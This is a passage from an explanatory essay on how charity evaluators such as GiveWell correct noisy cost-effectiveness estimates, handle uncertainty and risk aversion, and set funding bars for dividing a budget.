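An outsider may not know how noisy each trial was. Suppose the typical standard error is 2, and about two thirds of the trials have standard errors between 1 and 4. Expected true quality then peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8. Scores above that are more likely to come from very noisy trials, so expected quality falls as the score rises further. Readers who distrust a result that looks too good are doing roughly the same calculation.

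### Where does the prior come from?

Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models for about two and a half years, thinks charity evaluators can seldom use this remedy. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that the curse is a serious problem, but argues that a well-grounded prior requires many past predictions and precise measurements of what happened afterwards, and that most philanthropic programmes have neither.

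Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for an attempt to solve a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. Asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, one atheist might say 10% and another 0.001%. Both mean "unlikely", but a calculation that uses them gives answers 10,000 times apart. Smith doubts that writing a hunch as a probability distribution turns it into evidence.

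Karnofsky had accepted part of this in advance. He thought formal priors left out too much, and he preferred to state his intuitions openly and let others challenge them. Chris Smith found that odd. Smith argued that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, and that if Karnofsky couldn't, he was using ordinary good judgement and shouldn't call it Bayesian.

David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a worm disease, and assumed that a charity achieving this was in the top 5% of those working on the disease. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry thought GiveWell held something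 like the first view and Giving What We Can the second.

The ranking of the four invented programmes also depends on the prior.

| Prior mean | τ | Corrected values, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | A 8.5, C 8.2, D 6.8, B 6.2 |
| 5 | 4 | C 9.5, A 9.0, B 7.1, D 6.9 |
| 5 | 12 | B 13.9, C 13.1, A 9.9, D 7.0 |
| 0 | 4 | A 8.0, C 7.0, D 6.6, B 2.8 |

Statisticians often estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, a method called *empirical Bayes*. They subtract the average error variance from the variance of the estimates to get τ². Four programmes are far too few for a stable result. The method gives a τ of about 1.2 for A to D, but about 2.3 without B. With hundreds of programmes, it would be much more stable.

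Smith is right that evaluators often lack the data, but leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem. Taking estimates at face value gives the same answers as assuming that τ is infinite, which would make a programme at 1,000x as plausible beforehand as one at 5x, and nobody believes that. Karnofsky similarly argued that people who claim to have no useful prior do have one, since everyone has seen some actions and their results.

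A donor also doesn't need an exact prior to make a choice. With a prior mean of 5x, C ranks first for any τ between about 3.3 and 10.5, and B ranks first only above 10.5. A τ of 10.5 would mean that about one programme in six achieved more than 15x and nearly one in three did harm. A donor who finds that implausible can rule out B.

Smith advises using several models, asking experts who think differently, and funding programmes whose results people can observe quickly. He considers mosquito nets a good example, because trials, national malaria figures and laboratory tests of insecticide all support them. This advice, some of which Karnofsky also gave, is sound because several independent estimates that agree have a smaller combined error. But it doesn't remove the curse, because a programme that gets the most support from experts or models probably got some of it by luck.

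GiveWell relies mainly on sceptical discounts for each input. It argues that shrinking its final multiples as well would count the same doubts twice, although it could instead remove the discounts and shrink each multiple towards a prior for that programme. Readers who want to correct a published estimate therefore need to know how much it has already been adjusted for such doubts. We assume that the estimates for A to D have not been adjusted.

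### When precision predicts the true value

The formula assumes that noisy and precise estimates come from the same pool of programmes, but precision may be related to quality. If funders pay for large trials only of promising ideas, precise estimates will tend to belong to better programmes. The opposite could be true if evaluators have already found the best of the easily measured programmes and the remaining good ones are hard to measure.

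Jiafeng Chen studies this problem in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, using data on how poor children from different American neighbourhoods fare as adults. Neighbourhoods with more poor families give more precise estimates, and their children also tend to do worse. Shrinking every estimate towards one national average would therefore tend to make the results too high for neighbourhoods with many poor families and too low for those with few. Chen instead lets the prior's mean and spread depend on the standard error.

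In our example, this could reverse the ranking. Suppose programmes with a standard error near 10 averaged 9x instead of 5x. B's corrected value would be 9 + 0.14 × 11, or about 10.5x, and it would rank first. B would also rank first with any other average above about 7.8x. So a donor who defends B should argue that hard-to-measure programmes are better as a class, since the 20x estimate alone is weak evidence.

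How far to shrink an estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. Technology companies run thousands of randomised tests on their products and launch the changes that score best, so their forecasts are subject to the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each test its own prior variance, usually modest but occasionally large. The combined prior has heavier tails than a bell curve, so the model shrinks a precise result far from the average less than the simple formula does. This suits cost-effectiveness estimates, because a few programmes probably are far better than the rest.

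But errors can have heavy tails as well. The deworming spreadsheet was wrong by a factor of 96, which would be almost impossible if errors followed a bell curve. An extreme estimate warrants more suspicion than the formula implies if large mistakes are more common than outstanding programmes, and less if they are rarer. Nobody has good data on how often each occurs in charity evaluation.

Some economists correct for selection without a prior. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners* (2024), construct estimates and ranges for the top-ranked option that account for its having come first. Magne Mogstad and colleagues, in *Inference for Ranks* (2024), calculate the range of ranks an option could plausibly hold. Jiaying Gu and Roger Koenker, in *Invidious Comparisons* (2023), instead use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data, and study how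 to pick a top group while limiting the share of members that don't belong in it.

### Predictions against results

The best evidence for the curse would come from comparing predictions with later results. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos made a similar comparison in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) for "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter to encourage people to take up a benefit. Published academic trials reported an average increase in take-up of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials that two American "nudge units" ran on a total of 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

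DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Journals prefer large, significant effects, so relying on published results is like picking the highest estimates. An official who planned around the published average would have expected about six times the effect the nudge units achieved. But the nudges also differed between the published studies and the nudge units, which explains part of the gap.

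GiveWell has begun to check its own predictions. In a *lookback*, usually two or three years after making a grant, it estimates the grant's effects again using new data on costs, coverage and disease. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) reports the first two, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes others.

| Grant | Predicted | Later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
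| New Incentives, payments to parents for vaccinating children, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers for water | about half of people use them | about a sixth | 0.3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets, DRC | about 25% fewer child deaths | about the same | 1 |
| Results for Development, pneumonia medicine, Tanzania | broadly met its aims | about as cost-effective as modelled | 1 |

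New Incentives did better because it enrolled each child for about $20 instead of $40. The saving came partly from its growth and partly from a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency. Its multiple rose from 11x to about 25x. The vitamin A grant did worse because fewer Nigerian children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received capsules anyway. GiveWell had estimated 24x for the whole country and now estimates 2x to 11x, depending on the state.

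The dispensers show how a noisy input can make a programme look better than it is for years. Evidence Action's staff had checked how many households used the chlorine. A separate study in Kenya found much lower use, and GiveWell then paid an outside group to repeat the checks in the same places with the same written method. GiveWell concluded that the first surveyors had departed from the method, probably in choosing which households to visit and in reading the chlorine tests. Several small biases had multiplied, making the original estimate of use much too high.

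If the last two grants count as exactly on target, the geometric mean of the five ratios is about 0.66, so the typical grant achieved about a third less than predicted. The curse would lead us to expect a shortfall, but the ratios vary so much that this one is only about one standard error from zero, and GiveWell chose its first cases partly for their size and importance. The reviews show the size of the errors more clearly than their direction. Predictions were typically too high or too low by a factor of about two and a half. Chris Smith said this kind of record was missing, and it will become more useful as GiveWell adds grants.

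The later figures are estimates too. GiveWell can count the children a programme enrolled, but for most grants it still has to infer the deaths averted from older trials. The nets are a partial exception, because GiveWell's comparison of Congolese provinces used recent data on child deaths. In Tanzania, the share of health facilities stocking the medicine rose from about 50% to 90%, but the supply of other medicines also rose, though more slowly, so nobody knows how much of the increase the grant caused. The first lookback also contained a mistake, which GiveWell discovered less than two weeks after publication. The review that followed raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for New Incentives from about 27,000 to 45,000.

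Lookbacks cover only programmes that GiveWell funded, so they would miss a programme that GiveWell estimated at 8x and rejected under a 10x bar but that was really worth 16x. Alex Cohen, who leads the team that runs lookbacks, recalls that New Incentives was close to the bar when GiveWell first considered it, and says that turning it down would have been a mistake.

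## How to rank options whose ranges overlap

After the correction for noise, the estimates are 9.5x for programme C and 9.0x for programme A, but both are still uncertain. If their errors are independent, C has only about a 56% chance of being better. Funders often face near-ties like this, and they disagree about how much a wide range should count against a programme.

### From uncertain inputs to an uncertain result

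An analyst who enters one best guess for each input gets one result. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the analyst instead gives each input a range of values and a probability for each value. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the cost-effectiveness, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The analyst can then count how many runs came out above 10x or below 5x.

In 2023, GiveWell used a draft model to show what this might look like for mosquito nets in Uganda. The table gives four of the inputs and the result. A quarter of the possible values lie below the lower quartile and a quarter lie above the upper quartile.

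| | Lower quartile | Best guess | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child reached | $18 | $22 | $30 |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 45% | 51% | 58% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 7x | 18x | 27x |

That is a wider spread than programme B's, whose uncorrected estimate has quartiles of about 13x and 27x. GiveWell's staff chose the input ranges by judgement, partly because no statistical range exists for inputs such as the chance that another funder would have paid.

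The death rate affects the estimate most. GiveWell changed one input at a time in its finished model, which put Uganda at 15.5x. Moving the death rate between its quartiles took the result from 8x to 21x, while doing the same for the share of deaths prevented took it only from 14x to 17x.

The online guide *Incorporating uncertainty* points out that a case where everything goes badly, or one where everything goes well, is extremely unlikely. If the four inputs in the table all sat at their unfavourable quartiles and nothing else changed, Uganda would come out at about 4x. At their favourable quartiles, it would come out at about 43x. If the inputs are independent, all four would be at their unfavourable quartiles or worse in only about one in 256 runs.

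A simulation can also change the best guess itself. A reader of GiveWell's blog gave the example of text messages that remind parents about vaccinations. Suppose a reminder is worth $2 and is equally likely to cost $0.10 or $1. Dividing $2 by the average cost of $0.55 gives about $3.60 of value per dollar. But $1,000 buys $20,000 worth of reminders at the lower cost and $2,000 worth at the higher cost, an average of $11,000, or $11 per dollar. For a donor with a fixed sum to give, $11 is the right expected value, and it depends almost entirely on the chance that reminders cost only $0.10.

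### The chance of being best

A simulation of several programmes shows how often each one ranks first. For A to D, we can calculate this directly. After the correction, each programme's standard error is σ × √w, where σ is the original standard error and w is the weight on the estimate.

| Programme | Corrected value | Remaining standard error | Chance of being the best of the four | Chance of exceeding 6x |
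|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5 | 2.8 | 46% | 89% |
| A | 9.0 | 1.8 | 32% | 95% |
| B | 7.1 | 3.7 | 20% | 61% |
| D | 6.9 | 1.0 | 2% | 82% |

B and D have nearly the same expected value, but B is ten times as likely to be the best. B's wide range makes both very high and very low values more likely, so it is much less likely than D to meet a 6x threshold. Neither percentage accounts for how much good a programme does when it is the best or meets the threshold, or how little it does otherwise.

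Alex Bates, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a pharmaceutical company, makes the same point in *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022). A charity that comes first in a third of a model's runs shouldn't automatically get a third of the money, because it may do badly in the others.

Bates rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 model, which had at least 124 inputs, and gave each input a range of 5%, 20% or 50% either side of the best guess, depending on how well known its value seemed. Sightsavers, a charity with a deworming programme, came first by a small margin when the model used only the best guesses. Across 500 simulated runs, it came first in about a third, and Helen Keller Intl, which provides vitamin A, came first in about another third. The Against Malaria Foundation and two other deworming charities came first in most of the remaining runs.

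Malaria Consortium, which provides seasonal malaria drugs, had a good average but came first in only about 5% of runs. In runs where malaria was deadlier than expected, its drugs did more good, but so did the Against Malaria Foundation's nets, which were slightly ahead to begin with. A programme can therefore have a low chance of being best because its results rise and fall with those of a slightly better one, even if both would be excellent purchases.

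A funder sometimes needs to know only whether an input is above or below a threshold. Bates believed that GiveWell had left indirect malaria deaths out of its estimate for nets, and calculated that including them would make nets as cost-effective as Sightsavers only if there were 1.44 indirect deaths for each direct one. Bates understood GiveWell to consider 1.0 the highest plausible ratio, so nets would still have ranked below Sightsavers. That conclusion looks less secure now, because GiveWell has since considered net trials that imply a ratio of up to 1.5. GiveWell also replied that it had presented its calculation confusingly, but that none of its critics had identified exactly what was wrong with it.

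Other thresholds concern a donor's values, which a trial can't settle. Sightsavers mainly raises incomes, while Helen Keller Intl mainly saves lives. In Bates's model, a donor would prefer Sightsavers if they valued a year of life at less than 3.5 doublings of a person's yearly consumption, and Helen Keller Intl if they valued it at more.

### Did the order of GiveWell's charities hold up?

Bates found that the simulation changed the order of the averages, moving vitamin A and nets ahead of Sightsavers. Bates suspected this came from the range for the discount rate, the percentage by which the model reduces benefits for each year of delay. GiveWell used 4%, and Bates let it vary from 0% to 6% because 8% seemed absurd. That range favoured charities whose benefits last longest.

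Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao spent about 300 hours on a similar project, *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2022). The table converts their results into multiples of GiveWell's figure for cash transfers at the time.

| Charity | GiveWell's estimate | Simulated average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | 16.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 to 24.4 |
| New Incentives | 13.7 | 15.6 | 4.1 to 34.9 |
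| Against Malaria Foundation | 11.2 | 11.5 | 7.0 to 18.4 |
| Malaria Consortium | 9.3 | 9.5 | 5.9 to 13.5 |
| GiveDirectly | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

The order matches GiveWell's, but that is weak evidence that GiveWell had it right, because Nolan and colleagues centred every input on GiveWell's own value. The averages could therefore change only through the effect shown in the text-message example, and they rose by 2% to 14%. Bates, who gave one important input a skewed range, got a different order. Both results depend heavily on how the analysts chose the ranges, as Bates acknowledged, calling the ranges "finger in the air".

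Nolan and colleagues also modelled each charity separately, although the charities share many inputs. In a single run, saving a child's life could be worth more for Helen Keller Intl than for the Against Malaria Foundation. They recognised that this was impossible but had trouble running the models together. Uncertainty about a shared input usually affects all the charities in the same direction, so treating it as separate for each charity makes the differences between them look less certain than they are.

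### Haber's rule and GiveWell's answer

GiveWell funds programmes whose best guess of cost-effectiveness clears its bar, however wide the range around that guess. In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022), which shared first prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its models, Noah Haber argued that the optimizer's curse tilts this approach towards the most uncertain programmes, so GiveWell takes more risk than it intends. He proposed simulating each programme's cost-effectiveness and basing decisions on a low point in the distribution, such as the 20th percentile, which four out of five runs exceed.

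GiveWell said in December 2022 that the essay had moved it towards a more systematic approach to uncertainty, but worried that full simulation would make its models harder to follow. A year later it rejected the 20th-percentile rule. GiveWell's inputs already include sceptical discounts, so ranking by a low percentile would count the same doubt twice, penalising uncertain programmes such as deworming the most.

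The four invented programmes show the difference. The table gives the 20th percentile before and after the correction for noise.

| Programme | 20th percentile, uncorrected | 20th percentile, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| B | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| C | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| D | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Without the correction for noise, the cautious rule still ranks B first. The rule subtracts the same multiple of the standard error whether an estimate is modest or very high. It therefore takes too little off B, which loses 8.4 when the correction would have taken off 12.9, and too much off D, which loses 0.8 when it should lose about 0.1. It would also lower an estimate of 2x that probably came out too low by chance.

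The ranking also depends on the percentile used. On the uncorrected figures, C ranks first at the 15th percentile, but A ranks first at the 2nd. Nobody has a principled reason to choose the 20th percentile over the 15th.

With the correction, the rule ranks A first and C second, and B drops from third to last. GiveWell's objection to double counting applies here, because the corrected values already account for noise. Giving $100,000 to A rather than C loses about 150 units of expected value, slightly more than GiveWell assigns to saving a five-year-old's life.

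Haber also suggested ranking programmes by the probability that they beat a reference such as cash transfers. The ranking depends on which reference is used. Among the corrected programmes, D narrowly has the best chance of exceeding 3x, A has the best chance of exceeding 6x, and C has the best chance of exceeding 10x. This method doesn't measure how far a programme exceeds the reference, so it suits a funder who only wants to avoid bad grants.

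In *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, Rao tried a formal correction instead. With a prior averaging about 3x, New Incentives dropped from second place to fourth. The order didn't change when Rao included only an eighth of the measured uncertainty, so an analyst who puts ranges on only a few inputs may miss a change in ranking that full ranges would show.

We calculate from the published ranges that Rao's prior would cut the estimate for New Incentives from about 16x to between 3x and 4x. GiveWell's later review found that its first large grant to the charity had done about twice as much good as predicted. The result of one grant can't refute a rule meant for many, but GiveWell's objection applies here too, because Rao used the correction on estimates that GiveWell had already discounted. Rao no longer endorses every argument in the post.

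A commenter called Karthik also objected, in reply to Haber, that noise will rarely change the ranking if a few programmes really are far better than the rest, because an ordinary programme would need an enormous error to overtake them. In comments on GiveWell's answer, Karthik added that this holds only if large errors are rarer than outstanding programmes. The deworming spreadsheet that was wrong by a factor of 96 shows that large errors may not be rarer.

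GiveWell has the stronger argument about expected value, as long as its inputs reflect what it believes after weighing all the evidence. It admits that some did not, including its figures for insecticide resistance in Chad. But using a low percentile of the final result would not have corrected those figures, and might have made matters worse by penalising Chad again for having little data.

### Three reasons to prefer better evidence

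People may prefer well-proven programmes for different reasons. They may think that a noisy estimate is probably too high, in which case correcting it for noise already addresses their concern. They may dislike risk or ambiguity and accept less expected good to avoid it. Or they may want a funder to be able to justify its choices to donors. Only a dislike of risk or ambiguity is a reason to mark a programme down after correcting its estimate.

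Disliking risk makes obvious sense with one's own money. A second $100,000 improves most people's lives less than the first, so a sure $100,000 can be better than an even chance of $250,000. Lives are different, since the tenth child a programme saves matters as much as the first. But some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, argue that a rational person may still give extra weight to bad outcomes. On Buchak's theory, such a person values a gamble at

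worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the probability of the best outcome and r(p) is less than p for someone who dislikes risk. If r(p) is p², an even chance of saving three lives is worth 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 lives, so this person would rather save one life for certain.

The result depends on whether the person applies the formula to the state of the world or to their own contribution. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2024), Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas and colleagues argue that disliking risk in one's own contribution conflicts with real benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. Suppose a coin toss determines how many people in a village will survive an epidemic. Without a grant, nobody will survive on heads and ten people will on tails. With the grant, eleven will survive on heads and one on tails.

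| | Heads | Tails | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors without the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Survivors with the grant | 11 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Difference the grant makes | +11 | −9 | −4 |

The grant raises the number of survivors from ten to eleven in the better outcome and from none to one in the worse. Anyone who cares about the villagers should want it, however much they dislike risk. But a donor who applies the formula to the difference they make will refuse, because they might turn out to have done harm.

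Greaves and colleagues also show that donors who each avoid risk in their own contribution can together do less good. If 1,000 donors each choose to save one life for certain, they save 1,000 people. If each takes an independent even chance of saving three, they save about 1,500, with almost no chance of saving fewer than 1,350.

The source of the risk matters when ranking options. Most of the uncertainty about mosquito nets in Uganda, for example, comes from the malaria death rate. Nets do the most good if that rate is high, so, like insurance, they help most when people are worst off. This uncertainty is a reason to like nets more if one especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes for Ugandan children, but a reason to like them less if one fears making little difference.

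In *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* (2023), Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, also separated dislike of bad outcomes, dislike of making no difference and dislike of uncertain probabilities. Campaigns against caging hens did well under nearly all of these attitudes. Projects with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe did much worse for someone afraid of making no difference.

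Disliking uncertain probabilities, or *ambiguity*, is a separate attitude. Many people would rather bet on a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, even when they can choose which colour wins. A donor who feels the same way might not trust any single prior. The four priors tried earlier gave corrected values of 8.0x to 9.9x for A, 7.0x to 13.1x for C, 6.6x to 7.0x for D and 2.8x to 13.9x for B. A donor who judges each programme by its lowest value would choose A and put B last.

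Defenders of expected value reply that a cautious donor lets the least favourable prior decide, however implausible it is. They add that people the extra money would have helped go without so that the donor can have peace of mind. A large funder can also reduce its risk by spreading money across many grants, but this only helps with errors that differ between grants. If the figure for malaria deaths is too high everywhere, every malaria grant will do less good than expected.

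The strongest argument for caution seems to be accountability. A funder spends other people's money, and donors can't easily tell a reasonable gamble that failed from poor judgement or favouritism. Trials and records of results let others check its choices. Nolan and colleagues argue that published ranges would help too, because people could later see how often the true values fell inside them.

Accountability can affect expected value if donors give more to a funder they trust. Choosing A over C would do as much good overall if it brought in about 6% more money. If it would bring in less than that, the funder can often satisfy donors by publishing its reasons and tracking its results, without choosing a programme it expects to do less good.

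GiveWell has set a higher cost-effectiveness bar for programmes it is less confident in. In 2024 it used a bar of 8x for a mosquito-net grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, one of its top charities, which it chooses partly for its confidence in them. Its bar for grants outside that group was 10x (GiveWell, *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*, 2025). The higher bar has the same effect as cutting the estimates for those grants by 20% and holding them to 8x.

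### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation varies the numbers in a model but keeps its structure, so if analysts leave out a benefit or a harm, every run leaves it out too. GiveWell's deworming model had no input for the possibility, raised by SoGive, that dewormed workers may take jobs from others, so no simulation of that model would have included it, however wide the ranges.

In 2023, GiveWell assigned about five researchers to spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in the case for each of its four top charities. They found several problems that a simulation of the existing models could not have revealed:

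- GiveWell had modelled vitamin A as if nothing else protected the children, but some also received azithromycin, an antibiotic that prevents deaths. Allowing for the overlap could lower the estimate for vitamin A by roughly a sixth.
- It had assumed that 5% of people in the DRC would get nets without a campaign. Clinics there might be reaching 25% to 50% of children under three, which would lower cost-effectiveness by 15% to 30%.
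- Two international sources disagreed about child deaths in the Nigerian states where New Incentives worked, so that states with higher death rates in one tended to have lower rates in the other. GiveWell was using only one of them to help choose where to work.

The reviewers also judged the case for vitamin A "categorically more uncertain" than those for the other top charities. Yet in the simulation by Nolan and colleagues, vitamin A had the narrowest range of the five charities relative to its average. The large trials had produced precise figures, but the main doubt was whether those figures still applied. A range can therefore be narrow because the model omits the most important uncertainty.

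Wider ranges on more inputs can also make mistakes harder to spot. GiveWell's main model for nets had grown to 225 lines, and the reviewers thought its complexity had caused at least two errors. Some deworming programmes did harm in Bates's simulation, partly because it occasionally drew an impossible value for one input.

Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes another way to handle this. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, they look at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the organisation's record, and limit how much each can count, with tighter limits on the more uncertain ones.

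Suppose a speculative calculation puts a programme at 100x, but experts doubt it and similar programmes have failed. A sequence thinker who gives the calculation a 10% chance of being right, and assumes the programme is otherwise worthless, still values it at 10x and may fund it. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one consideration among several and probably turns the programme down. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was useful for generating ideas and exposing disagreements, but preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

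GiveWell still relies on this reasoning. Besides the estimate, its staff ask whether experts they trust are excited about a programme, whether the explanation of how it works is convincing, and whether its managers are likely to do a good job. GiveWell also spoke to people who make similar decisions in finance and philanthropy, and none of them would rely entirely on a quantitative model.

If a model puts one programme at 20x and another at 10x but the staff believe they are about equally good, the staff look for the inputs that cause the gap and reconsider those, rather than simply cutting the higher figure to 15x. This is a sensible use of intuition because it produces a specific claim that others can check.

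Cluster thinking has drawbacks. Two experts who have read the same trial don't provide two independent opinions, and a funder that likes an organisation can always find a perspective that favours it. GiveWell admits it has no settled method for weighing outside views consistently between programmes. One reader who worried about deworming's surprising trial result thought the remedy was a more sceptical model, and asked how the outside views had affected actual grants.

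Independent data are the most useful outside view because they can contradict the model. In a June 2026 webinar, Alex Cohen of GiveWell said the organization was trying to measure whether deaths and disease fall where New Incentives works, to check a model built from older trials. Cohen warned that staff can easily mistake 8x for a precise number and forget the "huge error bands" around it.

GiveWell has nonetheless been slow to publish those error bands. In 2023 it planned to add quartiles to the final estimates for its top charities. When a reader later asked about this, Cohen replied that GiveWell had run into problems with the full calculation and should still do it, though it would not base decisions on the result. GiveWell's September 2025 grant report for nets in Ondo gives quartiles for each main input but none for the total of 16x. Varying the death rate alone moves that total from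 8x to 25x. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a similar practice at another large funder, where staff often work out optimistic and pessimistic versions of an estimate but rarely run simulations.

When two estimates are close, GiveWell (2026) says it relies heavily on other factors, such as each organisation's track record. By that standard, A and C are tied, and a funder who trusts the people running A more can choose it even though its expected value per dollar is half a multiple lower than C's.

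## How to divide a budget among many options

The near-tie between C and A matters little to a funder who can pay for both. Large funders usually divide a budget among many programmes, each of which can use only a limited amount of money, so the size of the budget determines how far down the ranking the money goes.

### How a budget produces a bar

*Room for more funding* is how much more money a programme can use at about the same cost-effectiveness. Suppose C has room for $5m, A for $10m, B for $20m and D for $50m. The table ranks them by their noise-corrected values and shows where three different budgets would go.

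| Programme | Corrected value | Room | From $15m | From $30m | From $60m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5x | $5m | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| A | 9.0x | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| B | 7.07x | $20m | 0 | $15m | $20m |
| D | 6.88x | $50m | 0 | 0 | $25m |

B gets nothing from a $15m budget and $15m from a $30m budget, although its work, costs and evidence are the same in both cases. The funding bar falls to 7.07x when the money reaches B and to 6.88x when it reaches D. With exactly $15m, any bar above 7.07x and up to 9.0x gives the same grants.

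The bar also measures how much good additional money would do. A funder with $30m who receives another $1m gives it to B, where it produces about 21,000 units of value. If that funder spends $1m on a new programme, the money comes from B, so the new programme has to do better than 7.07x.

Ranking the programmes by their uncorrected estimates (B, C, A, D) does the most harm when money is short. With $15m, everything would go to B and do about 23% less good than if it had gone to C and A. On GiveWell's scale, that loss is worth about as much as saving 700 five-year-olds. With $30m, $5m would go to B instead of A, which would reduce the good done by about 4%. With $60m, the ranking error makes no difference, because B, C and A all get as much as they can use in either order.

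*Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) sets out this rule for a government agency with a fixed budget. In its example, the agency has 70 units of money and five possible projects.

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | all |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | all |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | two thirds |
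| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | none |

The total benefit is 180, the most the agency can get. Weinstein and Zeckhauser call the cut-off of 2.0 the critical ratio, and they show that it also works as a price. If the agency subtracted 2 units of benefit for every unit of money a project used, projects 4 and 3 would still show a gain, project 2 would break even and the others would show a loss. Staff who know the critical ratio can therefore judge each proposal as it arrives, without comparing it with all the others. R in the net-benefit formula, the most a health service will pay for a unit of health, serves the same purpose.

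The rule assumes that the agency can carry out two thirds of a project. If every project were all-or-nothing, the most it could achieve would be 160. It could reach that total by skipping project 2 and funding project 1, which does half as much good per unit of money but costs exactly the 20 units left over. Such leftovers matter less to a funder that makes many small grants.

### When each extra dollar does less

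Real programmes seldom keep the same cost-effectiveness up to a fixed limit. In 2024, GiveWell estimated that the cost-effectiveness of New Incentives ranged from 10x to 42x by location. If a programme starts in the most cost-effective places, its returns fall as it grows.

The funder then has to look at the last dollar in each programme. Let m₁(x₁) be the good done by the last dollar when the first programme has received x₁, and m₂(x₂) the same for the second. The best division of a budget M satisfies

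m₁(x₁) = m₂(x₂) = λ, with x₁ + x₂ = M.

If the last dollar achieved 8x in one programme and 6x in the other, moving a dollar from the second to the first would gain 2x. Moving money stops helping only when the last dollar achieves the same amount in both. That shared value, λ, is the funding bar. A programme gets nothing if its first dollar would achieve less than λ.

Suppose one programme starts at 10x and another at 8x, and each falls by 1x for every $10m it receives. The first $20m should all go to the first programme, which brings it down to 8x. After that, the two should share each further dollar equally. A budget of $40m therefore splits into $30m and $10m, and the bar is 7x.

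| Division of $40m | Last dollar in the first | Last dollar in the second | Total, as dollars at the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m and $10m | 7x | 7x | $330m |
| $20m and $20m | 8x | 6x | $320m |
| $10m and $30m | 9x | 5x | $290m |

Putting $10m in the wrong place loses only 3% of the good, but the loss quadruples if the amount doubles to $20m. A funder doesn't need to find the exact split, so long as it avoids a very bad one.

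At the best split, the first programme averages 8.5x and the second 7.5x, but the next dollar would achieve 7x in either, so a donor who compared averages would be misled. Room for more funding also depends on the minimum cost-effectiveness a donor will accept. The first programme can use $30m at 7x or better and $40m at 6x or better, so an estimate of its room for more funding needs to state that minimum.

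### GiveWell's changing bar

GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness bar by comparing the money it expects to have with the opportunities it expects to find. Bars set before November 2025 are stated in the older multiples of "cash".

| Date | Bar |
|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 8x |
| 2021 | 5x to 8x |
| Early 2022 | about 6x |
| August 2022 | 10x |
| August 2024 | 8x for top charities, 10x for other programmes |
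| November 2025 | 8x |
| May 2026 | 6x |

Programme D, at 6.88x, would have passed in early 2022, failed for almost four years, and passed again in 2026 without changing at all.

GiveWell raised its bar to 10x because it expected to have too little money. GiveWell (2022) expected to find up to about $750m of grants at 6x or better, but to receive only $500m to $600m. Financial markets had fallen, and its largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had cut its planned giving from a tentative $500m to $350m. When a reader asked why the bar should be 10x and not some other number, Miranda Kaplan replied that GiveWell makes grants all year, so if it had kept funding programmes at 6x, it might have had nothing left for a 10x programme in December. Kaplan agreed that the choice of level had been "somewhat arbitrary".

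GiveWell cut its bar to 6x because it expected more money. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it says it aims to set the bar at a level where it can fund everything it finds above it. GiveWell estimates that the cut may allow about $90m of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion it expects to grant this year, because most of the programmes it funds are well above the bar.

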